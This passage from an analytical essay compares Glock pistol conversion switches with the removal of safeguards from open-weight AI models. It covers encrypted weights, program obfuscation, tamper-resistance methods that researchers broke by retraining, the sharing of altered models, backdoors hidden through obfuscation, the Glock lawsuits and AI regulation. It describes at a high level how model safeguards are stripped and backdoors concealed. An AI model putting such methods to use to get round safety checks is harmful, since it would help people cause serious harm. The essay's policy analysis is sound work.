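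The customer can then query the model but cannot read its weights. Fine-tuning needs access to the weights, so the customer cannot train the refusals away unless the approved software allows it. The developer can also build in the separate filters that users of open models leave out, because the service would withhold the key from an altered version of the software.

*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, reports that encryption slows a Llama model with 8 billion weights by under 7 percent and one with 70 billion by almost nothing.

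The protection depends on the hardware and on whoever controls the keys. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* says the design stops an administrator from reading the memory or copying unencrypted weights off a disk. It does not protect against physical attacks, side channels (indirect leaks such as variations in timing), flaws in the software inside, or a compromised key-release administrator. Physical attack is a modest risk in a guarded data center, but it would be a much bigger one if millions of people had the machines at home and unlimited time to work on them.

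This is closer to running a closed model on someone else's premises than to open release, because the file is useless without a key and the developer decides which machines and software receive one. NVIDIA promises model providers that they will retain "exclusive control" of the weights even on a customer's premises. Developers of closed models have similar uses in mind. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) sets out design principles for confidential inference, and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* gives the security of Anthropic's own model weights as one of two main reasons to adopt it.

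An encrypted model may be enough for some customers. A hospital, for example, can use one and keep patient records in the building. But the hospital has to trust the developer to keep issuing keys, whereas a Glock works without its maker's continuing permission.

### What program obfuscation promises

Secure hardware requires trust in its manufacturer. Cryptographers have long hoped to get similar protection from mathematics alone, by converting a program into one that behaves the same way and runs on any computer but is impossible to understand.

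The strongest form of program obfuscation is virtual black-box obfuscation. Someone with the obfuscated program could learn only what they could learn by giving it inputs and reading the outputs. Having the file of a language model protected this way would reveal no more than using the model over the internet. *Exact Non-Identity Check and Gate-Teleportation-Based Indistinguishability Obfuscation are NP-hard* (2025) recounts that the researchers who defined this goal also proved that no method can achieve it for every program.

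The proof uses a program that reveals a secret password if its input is another program that behaves exactly as it does. Anyone who has the program, however scrambled, can feed it to itself and get the password. Someone who can only send it inputs has no such program to send, so having the code always reveals more than sending inputs does. The proof therefore rules out a general tool that can hide every program. Language models are not built like the program in the proof, so the proof leaves open whether some method could hide a particular model.

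Indistinguishability obfuscation is a weaker goal that avoids this problem. *Indistinguishability Obfuscation of Circuits and its Application in Security* (2022) gives the formal definition. If two programs *C₀* and *C₁* are the same size and give the same output for every input, nobody with realistic computing power can tell their obfuscated versions apart:

$$C_0(x) = C_1(x)\ \text{for all } x \;\Rightarrow\; iO(C_0) \approx iO(C_1)$$

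One way to do this is to list every program up to a certain size in a fixed order and publish the first one that behaves correctly. Two programs that do the same thing would then lead to the same published program, so nothing about the original survives except its behavior. The search is impractical for a large model, because there are about 10⁹⁰ possible programs only 300 bits long, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, and Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights take up trillions of bytes.

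Cryptographers have devised cleverer methods, but nobody appears to have applied one to anything near the size of a language model. Even less demanding kinds of cryptography are too slow, including homomorphic encryption, which computes on encrypted data, and multi-party computation, which splits the work so that no participant sees everything. Yang and colleagues report that both have orders of magnitude more overhead than running the model normally. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) also describes cryptographic computing as inefficient at the scale of large language models. With a thousandfold slowdown, a chatbot that normally writes 50 tokens a second would need 20 seconds per token.

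Even if obfuscation required little extra compute, people could train their own model on the obfuscated model's harmless answers. The new model would gain some of the original's ability without necessarily learning its refusals.

### What honest users lose

| | Fine-tuning for a new purpose | Compression | Study of the weights by outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| BECON | Mostly works | Not tested | Possible |
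| Spectral deformation | Blocked until someone undoes it | Breaks the model | Possible |
| TaylorMLP, if it had stayed secure | The usual light method fails | Could count as an attack | Partly blocked |
| Encrypted weights in secure hardware | Only as the developer allows | Only as the developer allows | Only as the developer allows |

These methods harm customization most. After BECON, Llama-2-7B learned to sort news articles slightly better than before, but its score after training on school mathematics fell from 18.2 to 16.0 percent. Spectral deformation would stop the hospital and the software firm from adapting the model at all. By comparison, Glock owners lost little when some older trigger parts no longer fitted the new pistols.

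Compression stores each weight with fewer digits so a model fits on a smaller machine. When Rosati and colleagues compressed a model after spectral deformation, it became numerically unstable. Weight-hiding formats conflict with compression in a different way. If a developer guarantees that nobody can run the model faster than the published format allows, a user who compresses it to save money breaks the format's security. Yang and colleagues list this as a valid attack under their definition.

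Repairing a model usually requires fine-tuning too. People who find that an open model refuses harmless medical questions, or makes consistent mistakes in their language, can fix it themselves. If a barrier blocks all training, they have to wait for the developer to fix it, and the developer may have moved on to a newer model. Secure hardware makes official repairs easier because the developer can stop issuing keys for a faulty version, but the keys could also stop if the developer goes out of business.

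Outside safety research may be the most serious loss, because much of the knowledge about these barriers comes from people who did not build them. Qi and colleagues found the weaknesses in TAR and representation noising by retraining the published weights, and Yang and colleagues broke TaylorMLP from its published design. Other researchers needed access to a model's internals to discover that it still recognized harmful requests after it had stopped refusing them. A developer could let researchers do the same work on encrypted weights, but it would choose who took part and what they could try.

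Hiding a model's workings could also protect a dishonest developer. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) considers a developer who plants a backdoor (a hidden trigger that changes the model's behavior) and then obfuscates the model. If indistinguishability obfuscation is possible, the developer can make the backdoor undetectable to anyone who inspects the published model.

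## Copies, existing stock and the duty to redesign

A barrier can pass every test and still prevent little harm. If one person gets past it and shares the result, others may not have to. Some people will also have an older or rival product that lacks the barrier. These limits also matter in the lawsuits against Glock, which concern how far a maker should be held responsible for what criminals do to its product.

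### One alteration, many users

Suppose 10,000 people each want a converted pistol, and another 10,000 want a model that no longer refuses. A redesign raises the time needed to convert a pistol from five minutes to five hours. A new safeguard raises the cost of altering the model from $100 to $10,000.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Time to convert one pistol | 5 minutes | 5 hours |
| Total labor for 10,000 pistols | About 833 hours | 50,000 hours |
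| Cost of altering the model once | $100 | $10,000 |
| Alteration cost per user, for 10,000 users | 1 cent | $1 |

The model's safeguard raises the cost a hundredfold and the pistol's only sixtyfold, yet the pistol's does far more. If *c* is the cost of one conversion, *C* the cost of altering the model, *d* the cost of downloading a copy and *N* the number of users, then the cost per user is

$$\text{pistol: } c \qquad\qquad \text{model: } \frac{C}{N} + d$$

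More users make the model cheaper for each of them but make no difference to the pistol.

The figure of 50,000 hours also assumes that nobody gives up. If only 500 of the 10,000 were willing to spend five hours, the redesign would prevent 95 percent of the conversions.

In practice, one person pays the whole bill, so what matters is whether anyone at all is able and willing to do the work and share it. If each of *N* people has an independent probability *p* of doing so, the probability that at least one does is

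$$1 - (1 - p)^N$$

Suppose the barrier stops all but one person in a thousand. Among 10,000 pistol owners, about ten would still convert their guns. Among 10,000 people who want the altered model, the chance that at least one produces and shares it is about 99.995 percent, and then all 10,000 can have it. To cut that chance to one half, the barrier would have to stop all but about one person in 14,400. The person who succeeds may not want to do harm, since some people remove refusals as a hobby or because they object to them on principle.

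Casper and colleagues counted thousands of altered text models, which suggests that plenty of people are willing to share them. But the count measures only supply, and downloads per file may range from almost none to a huge number. Many users have harmless reasons for wanting a model that never refuses, such as writing violent fiction. Public data don't seem to show how many use one to commit a crime.

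### Printed switches and expensive hardware

The contrast is less sharp in practice, because people can copy part of a pistol conversion too. Once someone shares a design file for a printed switch, others can use it without repeating the design work, much as people can use shared altered weights without repeating the alteration.

Anyone who converts a pistol needs the gun and a physical switch, and takes a legal risk. In Minnesota, possessing a machine gun or a conversion kit carries up to 20 years in prison, whereas downloading an altered model is generally legal. A redesign that forces people to work on the gun itself also keeps some of its value after a design file leaks, because each user still has to do that work.

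Renting machines that can run a very large model such as Kimi K3.1 Pro costs far more than the $1 in the example. People who use the original weights need the same machines, so the expense limits who can run the model but doesn't make safety removal less attractive. Online services that offer stripped copies spare users this expense. The police can trace these services' servers and customers, but someone running a small altered model at home is very hard to find.

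Delay also has some value. If a model stays among the best open ones for six months and removing its safeguards takes three, people have the altered version for only half of that time. Software makers could use the first three months to fix flaws that the model can find. So far the delay has been much shorter. The Combating Terrorism Center reports that people have removed the safeguards from large open models within days.

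### Old pistols and old weights

Glock's redesign doesn't change the pistols it has already sold. Keith Ellison, Minnesota's attorney general, said in 2024 that two of every three handguns sold in the United States were Glocks, according to Insurance Journal's *New Jersey, Minnesota Sue Glock Over Firearms With Adaptable Switches* (2024). That seems too high, because the City of Philadelphia puts Glocks at nearly 15 percent of the guns that ATF traces to crimes. Those guns include long guns, but a company with two-thirds of handgun sales would probably account for a larger share of traced guns.

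Even a much smaller share leaves a stock that will take decades to replace. Suppose owners have 10 million older pistols, Glock sells a million redesigned ones a year, and none wear out. After five years, two-thirds of the pistols would still be the old type, and after ten years, half would be. Someone who wants to convert a pistol will look for an old one, so the redesign could have little effect on crime until old pistols become scarce or expensive. Law360 reports that Connecticut's blocked sales ban covered only newly manufactured handguns, so it would not have changed this.

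Britain reduced its stock of blank-firing pistols with amnesties. Amnesties cannot work for weights, because someone who deletes a model can get another copy in an afternoon.

Weights go out of date much faster than pistols. A Glock from the 1990s is as deadly as a new one, but a model from 2024 is far behind the best open models of 2026. A developer that makes its next release tamper-resistant could therefore expect many people to switch to it because it is more capable. People who want a model without safeguards in order to do harm would have to use an older, weaker one.

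This helps only if the old models are not already dangerous enough to do serious harm. GLM-5.3, which reportedly turned Firefox's security fixes into working attacks, has weights that anyone can keep. Firefox's developers can make those attacks useless by shipping the fixes, but the model can still do the same with other software. Dangerous biological knowledge would be worse, because nobody can protect people against a biological attack as quickly as developers can patch software. A safeguard has to be ready before the release of the first model that crosses a dangerous threshold. If it arrives one generation later, it covers only the capabilities that the newer model adds.

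### Rival makers

A redesign by one company also leaves its competitors' products unchanged. In November 2025, 20 days after Glock confirmed the V Series, Connecticut's attorney general, William Tong, wrote to the gun maker Ruger about its RXM pistol. *Attorney General Tong to Ruger Over RXM Pistol Safety Risks* (Connecticut Attorney General's Office, 2025) says videos indicate that a switch can convert the RXM. It accuses Ruger of advertising how easily owners can modify its pistols, and contrasts the company with Glock and Shadow Systems, which were reportedly changing their designs.

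Tong relied on a state law passed that year, the Firearms Industry Responsibility Act, which requires companies to take reasonable steps to prevent the sale of guns whose design foreseeably promotes conversion. He asked what Ruger planned to do about the RXM and told it to keep any records of what it knew about Glock's actions. That request suggests one way a redesign can spread, because rivals will find it harder to claim that a change is impractical after one company has made it. The letter was only an accusation backed by videos, and Connecticut had not published a test of the RXM.

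Ruger is based in Connecticut, which gives the state plenty of power over it, but no single government has that much power over all open-weight developers. Moonshot and Z.ai are Chinese, OpenAI and Meta are American, and Mistral is French. If the United States required tamper resistance, Americans could still download unprotected weights from developers in other countries.

A person can get the abilities of the best model whose safeguards they can remove, no matter who made it or when it came out. Suppose a protected model scores 80 on a test of some dangerous skill and its best unprotected rival scores 75. The safeguard then lowers the best score available to that person by only five points. The developer may also lose customers, as it would with TAR, which lowered Llama's general knowledge score by about ten points. A developer acting alone therefore has only a weak commercial reason to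 accept that loss.

### The claims against Glock

Chicago filed the first of the current wave of lawsuits on March 19, 2024. *Attorney General Tong to Glock* (Connecticut Attorney General's Office, 2024) describes a letter later that month in which 13 attorneys general asked Glock to preserve its records on conversion, including records of any safer designs it had considered and what they would have cost. Several of the attorneys general's states have since sued.

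| Plaintiff | Filed | Main claims | Result so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chicago | March 2024, replaced in July | Unreasonable design and sale, deceptive practices, public nuisance | Judge refused to dismiss, September 2025 |
| Minnesota | December 2024 | Seven claims, including consumer fraud, negligence and defective design | Judge refused to dismiss, August 2025 |
| New Jersey | December 2024 | Public nuisance under a state gun-industry law, defective design | Judge refused to dismiss, October 2025 |
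| Baltimore and Maryland | February 2025 | Breach of a state gun-industry law, public nuisance | Judge refused to dismiss, March 2026 |
| Philadelphia | Complaint of March 2026 | Deceptive marketing | None known |
| Delaware | October 2026 | Breach of a state gun-sales law | None known |

Seattle also sued Glock and three dealers in September 2025.

The design claims allege that Glock knew its pistols could be easily converted and chose not to change them. The Minnesota Attorney General's Office (2024), in *Attorney General Ellison sues Glock for making and selling handguns*, says the company has known since at least 1988 that a small device could make its pistols fire automatically. New Jersey alleges that Glock ignored requests from police and officials for a new design, even though it had shown in Europe and elsewhere that it could make one. Delaware sued a year after Glock announced the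 V Series, so the redesign evidently did not settle the complaint about earlier sales. State of Delaware News' *Delaware files landmark lawsuit against Glock for enabling proliferation of illegal machine* (2026) reports the allegation that Glock knowingly designed, marketed and sold easily converted pistols, and WGMD's *Delaware Sues Glock Over Firearm Conversions* (2026) adds that the company is accused of ignoring warnings.

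The marketing claims are about Glock's promotion of automatic fire. Philadelphia's complaint describes a 2018 video on Glock's Instagram account in which a company representative empties a pistol with one pull of the trigger. The caption calls a fully automatic Glock more fun than an ordinary one, and the first commenter asks how to make a Glock fire that way. Philadelphia also says that many switches carry Glock's logo, although Glock does not make them, and that some owners have mailed switches to the company for repair. The city, whose own police use Glocks, says the case is not about lawful use of the pistols.

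Several plaintiffs want court orders as well as money. Minnesota has asked the court to order Glock to redesign its pistols. Chicago wants to end sales of easily converted pistols to its residents, and Everytown Law's *In Major Victory for Public Safety, Baltimore, Maryland Lawsuit Seeking to Hold* describes a similar demand on behalf of Maryland. A judge who granted any of these orders would have to decide how hard a pistol must be to convert for Glock to comply.

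In the Baltimore case, Glock argues in its *Defendants' Memorandum of Law in Support of Their Motion to Dismiss* (2025) that its pistols are popular with police and private owners partly because the design is simple. The plaintiffs treat that simplicity as part of the problem. Glock also argues that its pistols are safe when they leave the factory and become dangerous only when somebody commits a crime by adding a switch.

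### The federal shield law

Glock's main legal defense is the 2005 Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act. UB Law Forum's *Maryland's Challenge to Glock and the Limits of Federal Immunity* (2026) describes it as broadly protecting gun makers from lawsuits over criminal misuse of their products. The act has six exceptions, and the cases against Glock depend mostly on one. It allows a suit if the maker knowingly broke a law that applies to selling or marketing guns, and that violation was a proximate cause of the harm, meaning it was connected closely enough to the harm to support legal liability.

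Hennepin County District Court's *Order Denying Defendants' Motions to Dismiss* (2025) takes the Minnesota case through this exception in three steps:

1. Minnesota's laws against consumer fraud, deceptive trade practices and false advertising apply to guns, even though they also cover other goods.
2. The state alleges that Glock knowingly broke those laws and that this contributed to foreseeable conversions and shootings.
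3. One claim that fits the exception is enough to let the whole case continue, including the claims about negligence and design.

Other courts have disagreed about the third step and have tested each claim separately, which matters a great deal for any duty to redesign. The act has a separate exception for defective products, but it treats a deliberate criminal shooting as the only legal cause of the resulting injuries, so a claim that Glock's design was defective could easily fail on its own. In Minnesota, the design claim survived because it accompanied the claims about advertising. The judge did not decide whether the defective-product exception applied.

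The Austrian parent company cannot use the shield at all, because the act covers only makers with an American license.

In June 2025, the Supreme Court unanimously rejected a suit by Mexico that accused gun makers of aiding illegal sales to drug cartels. The Court held in *Smith & Wesson v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos* that sellers do not become responsible for crimes merely because they know that some customers will misuse their goods. Judge Lisa Adubato distinguished that case in the Superior Court of New Jersey's *Order Denying Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025) because New Jersey's complaint was much more specific, alleging that Glock deliberately designed a convertible pistol, marketed it and refused to change it.

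That distinction may not hold on appeal. Mexico had also complained about design, saying that the makers could have used serial numbers that were harder for criminals to remove. The Supreme Court replied that failing to add such a feature, when federal law did not require it, did not amount to helping criminals. Resistance to switches looks like the same kind of feature. The ruling threatens the consumer-fraud claims less, because they do not require proof that Glock helped anyone commit a crime.

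Glock also raises constitutional defenses, arguing that the suits punish protected speech and would in effect ban pistols that people have a right to buy. The Minnesota judge answered that the Constitution does not protect misleading advertising, and that the right to bear arms does not cover a company's right to sell them. The federal judge in Connecticut took a broader view of the right to bear arms when she blocked the state's sales ban, so appeal courts may have to choose between the two.

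Bloomberg Government's *Glock Inc. Must Face Chicago Lawsuit Over Pistol 'Switches'* (2025) reports that Judge Allen Walker also found that Chicago's suit fell within an exception to the shield law. Everytown Law's *In Major Victory for Public Safety, Chicago Lawsuit Seeking to Hold Glock* says that all the city's claims survived. Walker later refused to let Glock appeal early. Glock asked again after the Illinois Supreme Court allowed an early appeal in a similar case against Smith & Wesson, but the Circuit Court of Cook County's *Order Denying Reconsideration* (2026) rejects that request and refuses to pause the exchange of evidence. Walker accepted that both cases raise the question of whether the state's consumer-fraud law satisfies the exception, so the Smith & Wesson appeal could still affect Chicago's case.

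None of these rulings finds that Glock did anything wrong. A judge deciding whether to dismiss a case must assume the plaintiff's allegations are true. In Minnesota, a claim survives if any evidence the state might produce could support it. The Circuit Court for Baltimore City's *Memorandum Opinion* (2026) came at the same early stage. The exchange of evidence should reveal more about the designs Glock considered and why it rejected them.

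### Who should answer for a conversion

The National Rifle Association objects to the idea behind both the lawsuits and the state sales bans. Converting a pistol and possessing the switch are already crimes. NRA-ILA's *Connecticut's "Convertible Pistol" Ban Picks up Where California's Overreach Left Off* (2026), from the association's lobbying arm, calls the bans "precursor prohibitions" because they target what a gun could become. It suggests that a state could use the same reasoning to treat every lawful owner as a future criminal.

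This objection has some force. The person who fits a switch freely chooses to break the law, and almost no Glock owners do. If the police can punish that person, it may seem unfair to burden the company and its other customers as well.

The usual legal reply is that more than one party can be responsible for the same harm. In Minnesota, a criminal's act relieves an earlier wrongdoer of responsibility only if, among other conditions, it was not reasonably foreseeable. New Jersey excuses a manufacturer when someone misuses its product, unless the misuse was "objectively foreseeable". Glock can hardly say that it did not foresee switches, given the decades of reports and the correspondence with federal agencies that Minnesota cites in its complaint.

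Foreseeability cannot be the whole test, though. Car makers know that some drivers will speed, and knife makers know that some buyers will stab people. Minnesota's rule for defective designs therefore also weighs the likelihood and seriousness of the harm against the burden of preventing it. Let *B* be the cost of a precaution for each product, *L* the cost of the harm if it happens, and *P₀* and *P₁* its probability without and with the precaution. Roughly, a reasonable maker takes the precaution if

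$$B < (P_0 - P_1)\,L$$

For example, if one pistol in 10,000 will be converted and cause $1 million of harm, the average harm is $100 for each pistol sold. A $5 redesign that prevents half of this harm saves $50 per pistol, so it is worthwhile. If criminals adapt so quickly that it prevents only 2 percent, it saves $2, which is less than it costs. The case for a duty to redesign therefore depends partly on how well the redesign resists conversion, and nobody has measured that for the V Series.

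The V Series may help the plaintiffs in another way. American rules of evidence generally prevent them from using a later improvement to prove that an earlier design was defective, because allowing this would discourage companies from making improvements. But if Glock argued that a safer pistol was impossible, the plaintiffs could usually point to the one it now sells.

Safeguards for open-weight models do worse on both sides of this test. TAR reduces the model's general ability, which is a heavy burden. And because anyone who removes a safeguard can share copies of the altered weights, it has to stop nearly everyone before it lowers the probability of harm by much. A developer could reasonably say that it foresaw safety removal but had no effective way to prevent it. The harder question would then be whether it should have released the weights at all, or left out the dangerous ability.

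### What AI law says about modification

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, treats safety removal as foreseeable. Its introductory text lists "the potential to remove guardrails" among the factors that affect systemic risk, the act's term for large-scale harm from the most capable general-purpose models. The act presumes that a model poses such a risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Developers of open models below that threshold are exempt from some of the paperwork, but those above it must test their models and reduce systemic risks just as closed developers do. The rules apply to any model offered in the EU, wherever its developer is based.

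A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, explains how developers can meet these duties. It calls for safeguards that withstand pressure such as fine-tuning attacks, given how the developer releases the model. This is close to a duty to make open weights tamper-resistant, but the code sets no tampering budget, so a developer cannot tell how much resistance is enough. According to The Next Web's August 2026 article *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*, the European Commission has been able to enforce the rules since August 2, 2026, with fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

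People who modify a model can also take on a developer's duties. Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, this normally happens when the modification uses more than a third of the computing used to train the original. The rule therefore covers companies that build a substantially new model but nearly no one who removes an existing model's safeguards, because removal takes far less computing. Training takes about six operations per active weight per token, so fine-tuning a model with 100 billion active weights on 10,000 examples of 1,000 tokens each takes about 6 × 10¹⁸ operations. If the original took 3 × 10²⁵, the limit would be 10²⁵, more than a million times what the fine-tuning used.

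California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, mainly requires disclosure. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Developers of such models with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, which the law defines as foreseeable risks of events such as an attack that kills more than 50 people. The state can seek up to $1 million for each violation, including a company's failure to follow its own published plan. The law does not require safeguards to survive fine-tuning, so if a company promises little about altered copies, the state has few commitments about them to enforce.

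An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have gone much further by requiring developers to take reasonable care that their largest models, and copies that other people had fine-tuned using less than a set amount of computing power, did not cause critical harm. Governor Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. A year later he signed the ban on selling convertible pistols, so California now holds gun sellers to a stricter standard on foreseeable modification than it does AI developers.

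Congress has not passed a shield law for AI developers or a law that makes them responsible for altered models. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet*, from December 2026, compares three proposals: the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. All three would let the government block dangerous models, and the MONITOR Act would require approval before the release of an advanced one. For open weights, a check before release is far more useful than a penalty afterwards, because a developer that loses in court still cannot recall the copies.

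The SAFE AI Act would also make developers liable when a model takes unintended actions that harm third parties. It is unclear whether this would cover safety removal, because a stripped model that helps someone plan an attack is doing what its user intends but not what its developer intended. Courts would have to decide whose intention counts, and a developer would probably make Glock's argument that the person who altered the product is to blame.
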